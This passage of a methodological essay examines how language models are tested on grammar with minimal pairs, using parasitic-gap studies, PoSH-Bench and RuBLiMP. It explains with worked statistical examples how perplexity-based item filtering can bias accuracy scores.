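where f(w) reflects how common the word is in general, h(c) is whatever the context does to both of the tested words alike, and i(w, c) is what is left over for that particular combination. The direct margin still contains f, and the filler effect still contains h. Only the difference-in-differences removes both, leaving the combination of word and context, which is where a grammatical rule would show.

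To see how much f can matter, we can replace *you* with a name such as *Anna* that is 5 bits less probable in both contexts, giving surprisals of 11 and 9. The direct margin rises from −2 to +3, so the model now passes, even though neither the model nor the grammar of the sentences has changed. The difference-in-differences is still 5.

The difference-in-differences is also a lenient test, because a model passes with any value above zero. If each grammatical error added 10 bits of surprisal, as assumed in the earlier examples, a model that fully followed the rule would score 20: 10 bits for *you* after *who* and 10 for *soon* after *that*.

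### What Lan and colleagues found

These two tests are central to a dispute about parasitic gaps. English normally forbids a gap inside the subject of a clause, so *I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon* is ungrammatical. Replacing *you* with a second gap makes the sentence grammatical. *I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon* means that John's talking to some person will annoy that person. Linguists call the gap after *to* parasitic because it depends on the gap after *annoy*.

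Such sentences matter for the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which holds that children know more grammar than they could learn from the speech around them, so some of it must be innate. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy had argued that language models learn fillers, gaps and islands from text alone, which would undermine the argument as it applies to these constructions. Lan and colleagues replied with harder cases. Besides parasitic gaps, they tested across-the-board movement, in which two joined phrases both need a gap, as in *I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon*.

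The researchers generated 8,064 sets of four sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement, and tested seven models on them. The smallest two were trained on 8.6 million tokens of transcribed speech to children, roughly what a child hears in ten months. GPT-2 was trained on 8 billion tokens, which a child would need about 730 years to hear.

On the direct margin, GPT-3 did best, with 40.9% on parasitic gaps and 71.6% on across-the-board movement. No other model exceeded 18.1% on the first or 30.1% on the second. Guessing would give 50%, so the other models systematically assigned higher probability to the ungrammatical continuation. Lan and colleagues thought a bias towards common words like *you* might be hiding real knowledge, so they used the difference-in-differences to remove that bias. With this measure, scores rose for every model except one of the smallest.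 GPT-2's score on parasitic gaps, for example, rose from 5.6% to 68.8%. But only GPT-3 and GPT-J, an open model trained on about 402 billion tokens, did convincingly well.

A model could fail because its training text contains too little evidence or because it is a poor learner. To separate these explanations, Lan and colleagues added 200 simple example sentences for each construction to a collection of Wikipedia text and retrained a model on it. Its difference-in-differences score rose from 14.4% to 65.5% on parasitic gaps and from 56.7% to 97.2% on across-the-board movement. They tentatively conclude that the original text contained too little evidence.

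The retraining shows that the model could learn something from a few sentences, but it is less clear what it learned. The added sentences share their opening (*I know who John's …*) and some of their adverbs with the test items. Lan and colleagues point out that a model could pass the difference-in-differences test by learning that *who* makes *soon* more likely and *you* less likely anywhere later in the sentence. They set this possibility aside, but a tester could check it with a control such as *I know who said that the story is going to annoy you soon*. Here *who* is already the subject of *said*, so a gap after *annoy* would be ungrammatical. A model that had only linked *who* with *soon* would still give *soon* a higher probability.

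The original score of 14.4% is also odd. A model that ignored the filler should score around 50%, so something must have biased this one in the wrong direction. One possible reason is that the two contexts differ in more than the filler. The version without a filler is *I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy …*, which includes *Mary* because the first gap needs filling as well. The contexts therefore differ both in using *who* or *that* and in whether *Mary* is present, and the subtraction does not separate the effects of these changes.

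### Ambiguous items and new ones

Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025) argue in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* that the test sentences caused much of GPT-2's failure. For example, *John's talking to* is meant as a noun phrase, like *John's conversation with*, but it can also mean *John is talking to*. On that reading, *who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon* is close to a grammatical sentence meaning that the person John is talking to will annoy you. Other items contain phrases such as *Bob's decision to dance with*, which are complicated even before the gap.

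The researchers first reproduced the published scores and then removed the items with the *John's talking to* pattern. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write ten new items from a strict template and checked them by hand. The new items have simpler subjects, as in *I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon*. A companion paper, *Exploring Gaps in the APS* (2025), made a larger set in the same way and kept 33 of its 40 items. The other seven had a main verb, such as *believed*, that cannot introduce a clause with *who*.

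| Items | Number | Direct margin | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,064 | 5.6% | 68.8% |
| Original, without the ambiguous pattern | 5,760 | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| New | 10 | 60% | 80% |
| New, companion paper | 33 | 51.5% | 87.9% |

The gains from removing ambiguous items look small, though Pistotti and colleagues report them as highly significant. Their test assumes two independent groups, but they compared the full set of items with a subset of it. The fair comparison is between the items they kept and the 2,304 they removed. The published percentages imply that GPT-2 got about 2.1% of the removed items right by the direct margin and 58.3% by the difference-in-differences, compared with 7.0% and 72.9% of the items they kept. The overlap therefore led them to underestimate how much the ambiguous items lowered accuracy.

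However, the script filled its templates from short word lists, so those thousands of items are not separate observations. In the published excerpt, the only objects are *you*, *us* and *Kim*, and the only final verbs are *bother*, *annoy* and *disturb*. When items repeat this much, as they also do in CLAMS, significance tests that count each sentence as independent greatly overstate how precise the scores are.

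The rise to 80% on the ten new items could easily be luck, since a model with a true difference-in-differences score of 68.8% would get at least eight of the ten right about 35% of the time. The 33 items are better evidence, since such a model would get 29 or more of them right only about 1% of the time. But all 33 follow one template, and a language model wrote them. They show that GPT-2 does better on sentences about stories, pictures and critiques, but the improvement may not extend to parasitic gaps in general.

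Chance cannot explain the rise from 5.6% to 60% on the direct margin, even with ten items. Pistotti and colleagues attribute the rise to clearer sentences, but their template also replaced *you*, *us* and *Kim* with names such as *Anna*, *Leo* and *Nina*, and rarer objects raise the direct margin for the reason in the worked example. The companion set adds to this problem because it often compares a whole noun phrase, such as *the campaign*, with a single adverb, and summing the surprisal of two words against one favours the gap. The difference-in-differences is less sensitive to these changes, and it rose much less. A large part of the improvement on the direct margin may therefore have come from the choice of object.

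### Comparing the same word in both contexts

In the companion paper, Pistotti and colleagues criticise the tests as well as the sentences. They give GPT-2's surprisals for one of the original items, which begins *I know who Bob's talking to is about to bother* or *I know that Bob's talking to Jennifer is about to bother*:

| Context | *you* | *soon* | *you* minus *soon* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *who* | 4.14 | 22.98 | −18.84 |
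| *that* | 5.77 | 23.34 | −17.57 |

They argue that a direct margin of −18.84 bits is not evidence about syntax, because *soon* is so much rarer than *you*. Across all 8,064 items, the adverbs had on average about 11.5 bits more surprisal than the objects, a factor of roughly 2,900 in probability. A filler would have to overcome that difference for a typical item to pass.

They are right about the direct margin. The sentences in this comparison are not a good minimal pair in Hu and colleagues' sense, because adding *you* adds a person to the message. *Soon* is also only one of many ways to continue after a gap. A model might predict a gap and still give *soon* a low probability because it gives a full stop a high one. A low direct margin on these items is therefore weak evidence that GPT-2 lacks the rule.

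But word frequency doesn't explain why GPT-2 also fails this item on the difference-in-differences, which is −18.84 − (−17.57) = −1.27 bits. After *who*, the ungrammatical *you* became 1.63 bits more probable, when it should have become less probable. The cause might be the ambiguity of *Bob's talking to*, the absence of *Jennifer*, or a real gap in the model's grammatical knowledge.

Pistotti and colleagues prefer to measure the filler effect, comparing the same word after *who* and after *that*. They wrote eight versions of each item, so that the first gap could stay the same while the filler changed. A typical sentence is *The investigators know who the story about is likely to damage severely*. The average filler effects over the 33 items were:

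| Gap after *about* | Position after the final verb | Change in surprisal with *who* (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Gap | −2.61 |
| Yes | Filled | +1.32 |
| No | Gap | −3.50 |
| No | Filled | +4.22 |

All four effects differ reliably from zero and have the sign one would expect if a filler leads the model to assign a higher probability to a gap. They conclude from this that GPT-2 has robust knowledge of how fillers license gaps, and that the difference-in-differences obscures this knowledge.

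The two methods are closely related. When only the filler changes between contexts, the difference-in-differences equals the filler effect at the filled position minus the filler effect at the gap. In the first worked example, *who* raised the surprisal of *you* by 2 bits and lowered that of *soon* by 3, which gives the same result, 2 − (−3) = 5. Reporting the two effects separately adds information. If *who* had raised the surprisal of *you* by 8 bits and that of *soon* by 3, the difference-in-differences would still be 5, even though the filler would have made the gap less probable.

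Unlike the difference-in-differences, a filler effect on its own includes the general effect of the context. *The investigators know that the story about is likely to damage severely* is already ungrammatical at *about is*, so higher surprisal at *severely* might come from that earlier error rather than from the second gap. This explanation is unlikely because *who* lowers surprisal at the gap and raises it at the filled position, whereas a general effect would change both in the same direction. The best support for the conclusion of Pistotti and colleagues therefore comes from combining their filler effects, which amounts to a difference-in-differences.

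Combining them also shows that the difference-in-differences falls by about half when the first gap is present, from 4.22 + 3.50 = 7.72 bits to 1.32 + 2.61 = 3.93 bits. The paper does not discuss this contrast. GPT-2 is much less sensitive to the filler after a first gap, as if that gap had partly met the filler's requirement for one. That would be right for an ordinary sentence, but a parasitic gap construction requires the second gap just as much. The results are therefore stronger evidence that GPT-2 has learned simple filler-gap dependencies than that it has learned parasitic gaps. A general association between *who* and later gaps could still produce all four effects.

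Better items have shown that 5.6% was a poor estimate of what GPT-2 knows. They do not settle Lan and colleagues' argument about the poverty of the stimulus, because results from a model trained on centuries' worth of input are not evidence of what a child could learn in a few years. This problem is greater for larger models. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's judgments of English parasitic gaps were nearly perfect, but it used judgments instead of probabilities, and GPT-4 had far more training text than GPT-2. The argument depends on small models, which Pistotti and colleagues had not yet tested with their new items.

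Bazin and colleagues report scores of 31% and 49% on the original parasitic-gap items for the two models trained on speech to children, and present them as ordinary minimal-pair accuracies. But Lan and colleagues found no direct score above 18.1% for any model except GPT-3, so Bazin and colleagues' figures must come from the difference-in-differences. A reader who compared them with GPT-2's direct score of 5.6% would wrongly conclude that training on ten months' worth of text had produced better results than training on 730 years' worth.

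### Learning from child-sized data

Yang and colleagues built PoSH-Bench (2026) to test several poverty-of-the-stimulus cases on models with a realistic amount of training text. It leaves out parasitic gaps and covers four other phenomena, with 500 pairs in each of nine categories:

- Forming yes/no questions, as in *Will the man who did read the book leave?*
- Islands, as in *Who did he trust after seeing Jack?* against the ungrammatical *Who did he trust Jack after seeing?*
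- Binding, the rule that links *himself* or *herself* to the right noun.
- The contraction *wanna*, which is fine in *When do you wanna laugh?* but not in *Who do you wanna laugh?*

They trained models on collections of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words, and estimate that a child has heard between 10 and 50 million words by age five. The three smaller collections are mostly transcribed speech. They also made versions of these three without direct evidence, meaning sentences that directly demonstrate the rules. A model passes a pair if it assigns the grammatical sentence the lower perplexity. The table gives accuracies for a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2, and for a 5-gram model. The 10-million-word models were trained on the version without direct evidence.

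| Phenomenon | 5-gram, 10M words | Transformer, 10M words | 5-gram, 100M words | Transformer, 100M words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 58.3% | 68.2% | 63.9% | 81.5% |
| Yes/no questions | 60.7% | 55.7% | 57.5% | 51.9% |
| Binding | 45.3% | 52.8% | 43.4% | 73.1% |
| *Wanna* | 77.4% | 77.7% | 73.6% | 92.1% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the transformer beats chance on all four phenomena after 10 million words, even without direct evidence, and they take this to support the view that a learner can generalise without innate syntax. The 5-gram results weaken this claim. A model that sees only five words at a time does better than the transformer on questions and equally well on *wanna*, so beating chance on those pairs doesn't require any grasp of sentence structure. The results on islands and binding are more convincing, since the transformer outperforms the 5-gram model there and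 its lead grows with more text.

Putting direct evidence back into the training text made no consistent difference. Three attempts to give the models human-like biases, such as a preference for recent words that fades during training, raised scores on general grammar tests like BLiMP but not reliably on PoSH-Bench.

The *wanna* pairs would benefit from a difference-in-differences. The two sentences in each pair differ in the question word, so a model may favour *when* only because it goes better with *laugh*. Yang and colleagues suspect something like this in models that have rarely seen *wanna*. GPT-2 scored 43.6% on these pairs, and a transformer trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia scored 25.6%. *When do you want to laugh?* and *Who do you want to laugh?* are both grammatical, so they can serve as a control pair. Subtracting their margin from that of the *wanna* pair would remove the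 model's general preference for one question word.

Comparing models with children also means comparing across experimental conditions. On binding, children's accuracy rises from 57.5% soon after their fourth birthday to 89.4% at six, while the transformer is still at 73.1% after 100 million words. But the children answered by speaking or by acting out sentences, so Yang and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers directly. They compare the learning trajectories instead and conclude that children need less input for most of the phenomena. Trajectories are a better basis for comparison than single scores, but they also depend on how hard each task is.

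Different tests can disagree about which constructions are hard. Yang and colleagues found that transformers had more trouble with gaps inside complex noun phrases than with two other kinds of island, *whether* clauses and clauses like *after seeing Jack*. They report that Chang and colleagues, using stricter criteria, found in 2025 that models trained on 10 to 100 million words fail to learn those other two.

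Desai and Nair avoid some of these difficulties by changing a model's internal activity instead of comparing its probabilities across constructions. They used a GPT-2-style model trained on about 100 million words for the BabyLM challenge, and looked for a direction in its activations that represents whether a filler is present. They then copied that component from a sentence with a filler into one without, and checked whether the model's next-word prediction shifted from an object such as *him* to the question mark that would follow a gap. If a component learned from questions also works in sentences like *This robot, the student made*, the model must use some of the same mechanisms for both constructions.

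They found signs of such sharing. This is stronger evidence of a common mechanism than similar accuracies on two constructions would be, because a model could reach those with a separate word-based shortcut for each. But the effect varied with the words and constructions involved, and it required far more text than children need to become sensitive to fillers and gaps, which they do at around 18 months.

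## How filtering by perplexity changes the result

The perplexity filter in the first section's example did not change the score, because the pair it kept and the pair it dropped had the same margin. In real test sets the margins vary, and each one is computed from the same probabilities that the filter uses. Filtering can therefore change the score even though the model stays the same.

### Why testers filter

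Many testers filter by perplexity to remove the implausible sentences that templates can produce. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues criticised BLiMP for containing such sentences, and computing perplexity is easier than asking speakers to judge them. *Towards Human Cognition* (2025), which built a set of 4,896 sentences for research on syntactic priming, used a cut-off of 300 and treated lower perplexity as a sign of more natural text. *BASPRO* (2023), a tool that picks Mandarin sentences for speech recordings, drops everything above 4.0. The two cut-offs differ so much because perplexity depends on the model, the tokeniser and the kind of text, so a tester can't reuse a cut-off from someone else's work. *BASPRO* also acknowledges that perplexity is sometimes a poor guide to whether a sentence is understandable, and that its filters let some illogical sentences through.

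Other testers filter to remove text that the models may have seen in training, as Taktasheva and colleagues did for the Russian set RuBLiMP. They assumed that a sentence from the training text is less likely to contain very improbable tokens. For each grammatical sentence, they took the 60% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averaged their log-probabilities. (Averaging over all the tokens would rank sentences exactly as perplexity does.) They kept a pair only if this average was below a threshold for all 25 models they planned to test. They set the threshold so that 1,000 pairs remained for each contrast, from a starting pool of up to 350,000.

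A filter can also make a test harder. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied a method that trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations, removes the test items that most of them get right, and repeats. The method selects items by correct answers instead of probabilities, but it causes related problems. It can also increase the share of mislabeled items, since a model often "fails" an item whose label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that keeping the images that image-recognition models got wrong raised the share with wrong labels.

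Filtering for naturalness keeps the sentences to which a model assigns high probability. Testers who want to exclude training text, or who treat high perplexity as a sign of difficulty, keep the low-probability sentences instead.

### How the selection reaches the margin

Write the two log-probabilities in a pair as

grammatical sentence: m + e

ungrammatical sentence: m − g + e′

Here *m* is the content that the two sentences share, measured in bits. It covers message probability and anything else that raises or lowers both sentences equally. The model's true average preference for the grammatical sentence is *g*, and *e* and *e′* are variation specific to each sentence, averaging zero. Subtracting gives

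margin = g + e − e′

The shared content cancels in a good pair, but *e* does not. Suppose *The author laughs* appears in a popular novel in a model's training data, so that *laughs* has a surprisal of 8 bits instead of the 10 in the first section's table. The log-probability of the grammatical sentence rises from −25 to −23 while the ungrammatical one stays at −30, so the margin grows from 5 bits to 7 even though the model hasn't learned anything more about agreement.

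Filtering on the perplexity of the grammatical sentence selects on *m* + *e*. Probable sentences tend to have a high *m*, which doesn't affect the margin, and a high *e*, which adds directly to it. Keeping only the probable sentences therefore raises the average margin, and keeping only the improbable ones lowers it.

A perplexity filter can usefully remove sentences that the model memorised in training. Memorising a sentence raises its *e*, because the training text contains the original but not its altered partner, and this inflates the pair's margin. But the filter also removes sentences that the model finds probable for other reasons, so the remaining sentences have a below-average *e*.

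### A worked example

This and the following examples use invented values. Let *m*, *e* and *e′* be independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 2 bits, and let *g* be 1 bit. All the sentences have the same number of tokens, so perplexity and log-probability rank them identically.

The margin is then 1 + e − e′, with a standard deviation of √(4 + 4) ≈ 2.83 bits, and it is positive in 64% of pairs. The table shows the effect of filtering on the grammatical sentence.

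| Pairs kept | Average margin (bits) | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 | 64% |
| Half with the most probable grammatical sentences | 2.1 | 79% |
| Half with the least probable grammatical sentences | −0.1 | 48% |
| Tenth with the most probable grammatical sentences | 3.5 | 92% |
| Tenth with the least probable grammatical sentences | −1.5 | 28% |

The model's preference *g* is 1 bit throughout. But depending on the filter, a tester could report that the model has nearly mastered the rule, is guessing, or systematically prefers the ungrammatical sentence.

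Filtering on the ungrammatical sentence reverses the pattern. Keeping the half of the pairs with the most probable ungrammatical sentences lowers accuracy to 48%, because it selects for high *e′*, which the margin subtracts. Keeping the other half raises accuracy to 79%.

In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) call this kind of error circular analysis, which means using the same data to choose the cases and to measure the result. They write that selection is harmless when the result would be statistically independent of the selection rule if there were no real effect. A filter on one sentence of the pair does not meet that condition whenever *e* varies.

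### Why uniform template sets are hit harder

The size of the bias depends on how much of the variation in sentence probability comes from *e*. When a grammatical sentence is 1 bit more probable than average, the part of that bit due to *e* is, on average,

variance of e / (variance of m + variance of e)

In the example this is 4/(4 + 4), or one half. If *m* has a standard deviation of 10 bits instead of 2, it falls to 4/(100 + 4), or about 4%, and the filter sorts the sentences almost entirely by content.

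| Standard deviation of *m* (bits) | Correlation between the two log-probabilities in a pair | Accuracy, most probable half | Accuracy, least probable half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 87% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 79% | 48% |
| 10 | 0.96 | 68% | 60% |

The spread of *m* is wide in a test set whose sentences cover many topics and lengths, but narrow in one made from a few templates and a short word list, because those sentences share most of their content. A filter then sorts the sentences mainly by *e*. The Russian part of CLAMS has a tiny vocabulary, so it probably lies closer to the top of the table than a set drawn from Wikipedia. Using a smaller vocabulary to control the test better can therefore make a filter more damaging.

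The strong correlation that Hu and colleagues found within pairs suggests that *m* varies widely in their data. But they pooled many constructions, whose sentences differ in length and content. If a tester sets a separate cut-off for each construction, as Taktasheva and colleagues did, only the spread of *m* within each construction matters, and it can be much smaller.

### Filtering on both sentences

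A tester can filter on the pair's average log-probability instead:

average = m − g/2 + (e + e′)/2

A high *e* raises both the average and the margin, while a high *e′* raises the average and lowers the margin. If *e* and *e′* vary equally, these effects cancel, and the average is uncorrelated with the margin. With normal variables, this makes the two independent, so accuracy is 64% in both the half with the highest averages and the half with the lowest.

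The offset fails when one kind of sentence varies more than the other. If the standard deviation of *e′* is 3 bits and everything else stays the same, unfiltered accuracy is 61%. Accuracy is 53% in the half with the highest averages and 69% in the half with the lowest, because a high average is now more likely to reflect a high *e′* than a high *e*.

Hu and colleagues' account suggests that *e′* varies more than *e*. In their account, the log-probability of a grammatical sentence is roughly that of its message. The log-probability of an ungrammatical sentence also depends on how easily writers make the error and on which other sentences are one error away, and both differ from pair to pair. Taken literally, the account implies that *e* is close to zero, so filtering on the grammatical sentence would introduce almost no bias, while filtering on the average would bias the result. Real models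 depart from the account, for example when they have memorised a sentence, so a tester has to measure how much *e* and *e′* vary before trusting either filter.

Requiring both sentences to pass has a different effect from filtering on their average. If each sentence must be more probable than the median for its own type, the average margin stays at 1 bit, but accuracy rises to 69%. Pairs in which *e* and *e′* are far apart tend to have one sentence that fails, so the filter removes extreme margins in both directions and leaves fewer below zero. If both sentences must instead exceed the same cut-off, set at the average for grammatical sentences, accuracy falls to 60%. The ungrammatical sentence is usually the less probable of the two, so a single cut-off mainly selects pairs with a high *e′*.

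### When another model does the filtering

Testers often filter with one model and test another. This keeps filtering from changing the tested model's score only to the extent that the two models' item-specific variation is unrelated. In the original example, suppose *m* is the same for both models and their values of *e* have a correlation of 0.5. The tested model scores 71% on the half that is more probable under the filter model and 56% on the other half. With no correlation, it scores 64% on both halves, and with perfect correlation, it scores the 79% and 48% shown in the table.

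A filter can therefore make one model score higher than another that has the same grammatical knowledge. Suppose models A and B have equal knowledge, but the other variation in their probabilities is unrelated, and the tester keeps only the half of the pairs to which A assigns the lowest probability. A then scores 48% and B scores 64%, although both would have scored 64% on the full set. A model related to A would score somewhere in between.

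Models that share training text or a base model are likely to have correlated variation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. Two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed more than 99% of the time, although their developers have not stated any direct relationship between them. Pairs of accurate models agreed more often than pairs of weaker ones. These figures are for answers to questions, not sentence probabilities, so they do not give a value for the correlation in the example. They do show that coming from different companies is poor evidence that two models are independent.

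When a filter drops the items that models get right, a model's own vote in the filter cannot raise its score, provided the same answers are used for filtering and scoring. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, considers a panel of models that vote on each item, with an item dropped once enough of them solve it. One model's vote matters only when the item is one correct answer short of being dropped, and the item is then removed only if that model solves it. For other answers, such as those of a related model, the direction of the bias isn't guaranteed and has to be measured.

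Whether a perplexity filter raises or lowers scores depends on which sentence in each pair the tester filters on and whether the tester keeps the low- or high-perplexity ones. How much the scores change also depends on the model used for filtering. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that legal questions filtered until one model scored at chance still had flaws that stronger models could exploit.

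### When conditions lose different numbers of items

When an experiment compares two conditions, such as sentences with and without an attractor, the sentences in one condition are usually less probable overall, so applying the same perplexity cut-off to both removes more sentences from that condition.

Suppose an attractor lowers the average *m* by 4 bits but has no effect on agreement. In both conditions, *g* is 1 bit, the standard deviations are 2 bits, and unfiltered accuracy is 64%. The tester applies the same cut-off to the grammatical sentences in both conditions, midway between the two averages.

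| | Without attractor | With attractor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs above the cut-off | 76% | 24% |
| Accuracy on those pairs | 72% | 87% |
| Share of pairs below the cut-off | 24% | 76% |
| Accuracy on those pairs | 37% | 57% |

If the tester keeps the pairs above the cut-off, the attractor seems to improve agreement by 15 points. A sentence with an attractor starts 4 bits lower, so it usually passes only if *e* is high, which also makes its margin larger. Keeping the pairs below the cut-off also makes the attractor look helpful, because a sentence without one falls that low only if *e* is unusually low. Either filter could hide a real but moderate difficulty or make it look like a benefit.

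The filter also breaks up matched items, because many of them survive in only one condition.

Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, dealt with unequal loss of test pairs in a different kind of experiment. They trained models on altered versions of English, including one without words like *the* and *is*, and altered the BLiMP sentences to match. In some versions, the two sentences of a pair became identical. If a pair dropped out in one version, they removed it for every model, so they tested all the models on the same underlying pairs. They call this step intersection filtering.

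Keeping an item only if its sentences pass in both conditions works well when the reason for dropping a pair has nothing to do with a model's probabilities, as in that case. With a perplexity filter, this rule restores the matching, but the comparison remains biased even with equal numbers of items. Whether an item survives usually depends on its sentences in the less probable condition, and the surviving sentences in that condition still have a higher *e* than their counterparts.

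### Rare constructions, length and vocabulary

A filter sometimes removes the sentences the tester wanted to study. Parasitic gaps, clauses nested inside clauses and objects at the front of a sentence are all rare, so a filter for naturalness flags them as unnatural.

Suppose a test combines a common construction with one that is 8 bits less probable on average, and a filter removes every sentence less probable than the common construction's average. With the same standard deviations as before, half of the common sentences pass, but only about 2 in every 1,000 of the rare ones do. The rare sentences that pass would also overstate the model's accuracy on that construction, because they need such a high *e* to pass that the model would get about 99% of them right, compared with 64% before filtering. A filter that keeps improbable sentences instead fills the test with rare constructions. Either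 filter changes the overall accuracy, even if accuracy on each construction stays the same.

Filtering also changes the length of the sentences that remain, and whether they are shorter or longer depends on the measure. In the previous section's invented example, adding an attractor lowered both the log-probability (from −25 bits to −42) and the perplexity (from 76 to 64). A cut-off of −30 bits keeps only the short sentence without the attractor, while a perplexity cut-off of 70 keeps only the long one. The tester may describe both as filters for predictable sentences.

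Sentence length matters because it correlates with other properties of the test. On RuBLiMP, Taktasheva and colleagues found that the models' accuracy rose with sentence length. They note that the shortest sentences, of 6 to 10 tokens, include pairs on the most difficult phenomena, such as negation and reflexives. A filter that removed short sentences from a set like this would raise the score partly by removing pairs that test these phenomena.

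Filtering also changes the vocabulary. A filter that drops *farrier* and keeps *author* moves the test towards common words, while a filter meant to remove training text moves it towards rare ones. Taktasheva and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may select sentences with rare words and so lower scores. They also report that 87.4% of the tokens in the final grammatical sentences are of types that occur at least once per million in their corpus, so most of the words are not rare. But that figure covers only the sentences that remained, and we would have to compare them with the removed sentences to tell whether the filter shifted the vocabulary.

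Pairing only partly corrects for these shifts. It removes whatever the two sentences share, but a model may have learned a rule better for common nouns than for rare ones. In that case, *g* itself differs between the kept and dropped pairs, and the change in the score reflects both this real difference and the selection on *e*.

### Is the score accurate for the filtered set?

A tester might reply that nothing is wrong with the filtered result. The model did prefer the grammatical sentence in 79% of the remaining pairs, every test covers a limited set of sentences, and the sentences a template generates are not a natural population even before filtering.

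The reply is correct about the percentage, and several claims still hold. The tester can say how the model did on these particular pairs, or that one model got more of them right than another. The tester can also predict the score on new pairs if they come from the same source and the same model filters them with the same cut-off. For someone who only needs to know how a model will do on sentences it finds predictable, 79% is the right number.

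The reply does not justify a claim about how well the model knows the rule, because *g* is 1 bit whether the score is 79% or 48%. The unfiltered set may be artificial, but the tester chose it without looking at the model's probabilities, so high and low values of *e* are equally common in it. The reply also does not justify comparing conditions when a cut-off removed a larger share of sentences from some than from others, or claiming that one model knows more grammar than another when the filter depended on one of them.

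Getting from the filtered set to the full one requires the results on the dropped pairs. Li gives the relation for filters that remove whole items. If *W* is the share removed, the difference between two models' scores on the full set is

full difference = (1 − W) × difference on kept items + W × difference on dropped items

The more pairs a filter removes, the less we can infer about the full set from the kept pairs alone. Suppose model A leads model B by 10 points on the kept pairs. If the filter removed half the pairs, model B must lead by more than 10 points on the removed half to be ahead overall. If the filter kept 1,000 of 350,000 pairs, a lead of about 0.03 points on the removed pairs is enough.

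Psycholinguists have run into a similar problem when choosing words for experiments. In *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues (2019) used data on how accurately listeners recognised 1,081 spoken words in noise. They searched for groups of 50 words that matched on the relevant control variables, and could find groups in which a property of words had a strong positive effect and others in which the same property had a strong negative effect. They used the recognition scores to find these groups, which a careful experimenter would avoid. A perplexity filter also selects items without using the outcome, which here is the margin, but it does use one of the two numbers from which the margin is computed.

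Splitting the results by perplexity can create a gap in scores even when the model's preference for the grammatical sentence is equally strong in both halves. In the worked example, the model scores 79% on predictable sentences and 48% on unpredictable ones, which could be misread as evidence that it applies the rule only in familiar text. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe the same error in neuroscience, where researchers divide neurons by their activity before a treatment and find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones less so. Noise alone produces that pattern, because extreme measurements tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. A model that does know the rule better in familiar sentences would also show a gap, so the tester needs to sort the sentences by something other than the probabilities being scored.

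## What model-filtered test sets have shown, and how to select items instead

The previous section used invented numbers to show how a filter can change a score while the model stays the same. Taktasheva and colleagues measured how much difference a filter made on the Russian set RuBLiMP. They filtered its pairs to exclude sentences from the models' training text, and also scored 25 models on unfiltered pairs for comparison.

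### How the Russian filter works

The average over improbable tokens that the previous section described is called MIN-K% PROB. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed it as a way of guessing whether a text was part of a model's training data:

MIN-K% PROB(s) = (1/E) × Σ log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

The sum covers only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and E is the number of those tokens. A high average suggests that the text was in the training data.

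In the first section, the four tokens of *The author laughs* (including the full stop) had surprisals of 4, 9, 10 and 2 bits. With K = 50, the score is the average log probability of the two least probable tokens, *author* and *laughs*, which is −9.5 bits. Replacing *author* with *farrier*, at 17 bits, lowers the score to −13.5 bits. If the cut-off is −12 bits, a filter meant to remove training text drops the sentence about the author and keeps the one about the farrier, even if neither was in the training data.

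The RuBLiMP paper is inconsistent about which sentences the filter keeps. Its overview describes the threshold as an upper limit, which would keep sentences that don't look like training text. But its description of the experiment mentions selecting pairs "with the maximum MIN-K% PROB", which would keep the sentences that look most like it. The upper limit fits both the filter's purpose and the results, because keeping improbable grammatical sentences should lower accuracy, and accuracy fell for nearly every model.

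### How far the scores fell

For each of the 45 contrasts, Taktasheva and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs at random, repeated the draw 100 times and averaged the accuracies. They compared this average with accuracy on 1,000 filtered pairs. With K at 60, the value they chose for the final test, 23 of the 25 models lost between 3.6 and 12 percentage points. The average change across all 25 was −6.9 points. With K at 30, the drops were smaller, from 2.9 to 9.6 points.

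Two multilingual models, RemBERT and MDeBERTa, gained 1.3 and 3.1 points, which Taktasheva and colleagues relate to both models performing close to chance. XGLM-1.7B, also multilingual, lost 12 points, more than any other model, and scores 53% on the final test, which is also close to chance. Someone who saw only the filtered scores would think it had learned almost nothing about Russian grammar, although it did clearly better than chance on randomly selected pairs.

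The best model might well have matched people if the test pairs had been chosen at random instead of filtered. The Russian model ruGPT-3.5 scores 95.7% on the final test and crowd workers scored 98.6% on a sample of it, so Taktasheva and colleagues conclude that the model falls short of humans. Adding back the 3.6 points that the model lost to filtering puts it at about 99%. The crowd workers judged only filtered pairs, so nobody knows how they would have done on random ones, but they had little room to improve.

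Filtering also widened the accuracy gap between the Russian and multilingual models. The eight Russian models lost an average of 5.6 points, while the multilingual models, apart from the two that gained, lost almost 9. The filter didn't necessarily shrink the multilingual models' margins more, because a model close to 100% can lose a lot of margin without failing many more pairs.

### Memorised sentences or rare words?

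The filter may have lowered scores by removing memorised sentences, whose margins were too large. It may also have lowered them by selecting sentences with rare words, or sentences that happen to get a low probability from a model, which would make the margins too small. Taktasheva and colleagues compared filtered pairs only with random pairs, and the filtered pairs would be harder under either explanation. We therefore can't work out from the size of the drop how much memorisation the filter removed.

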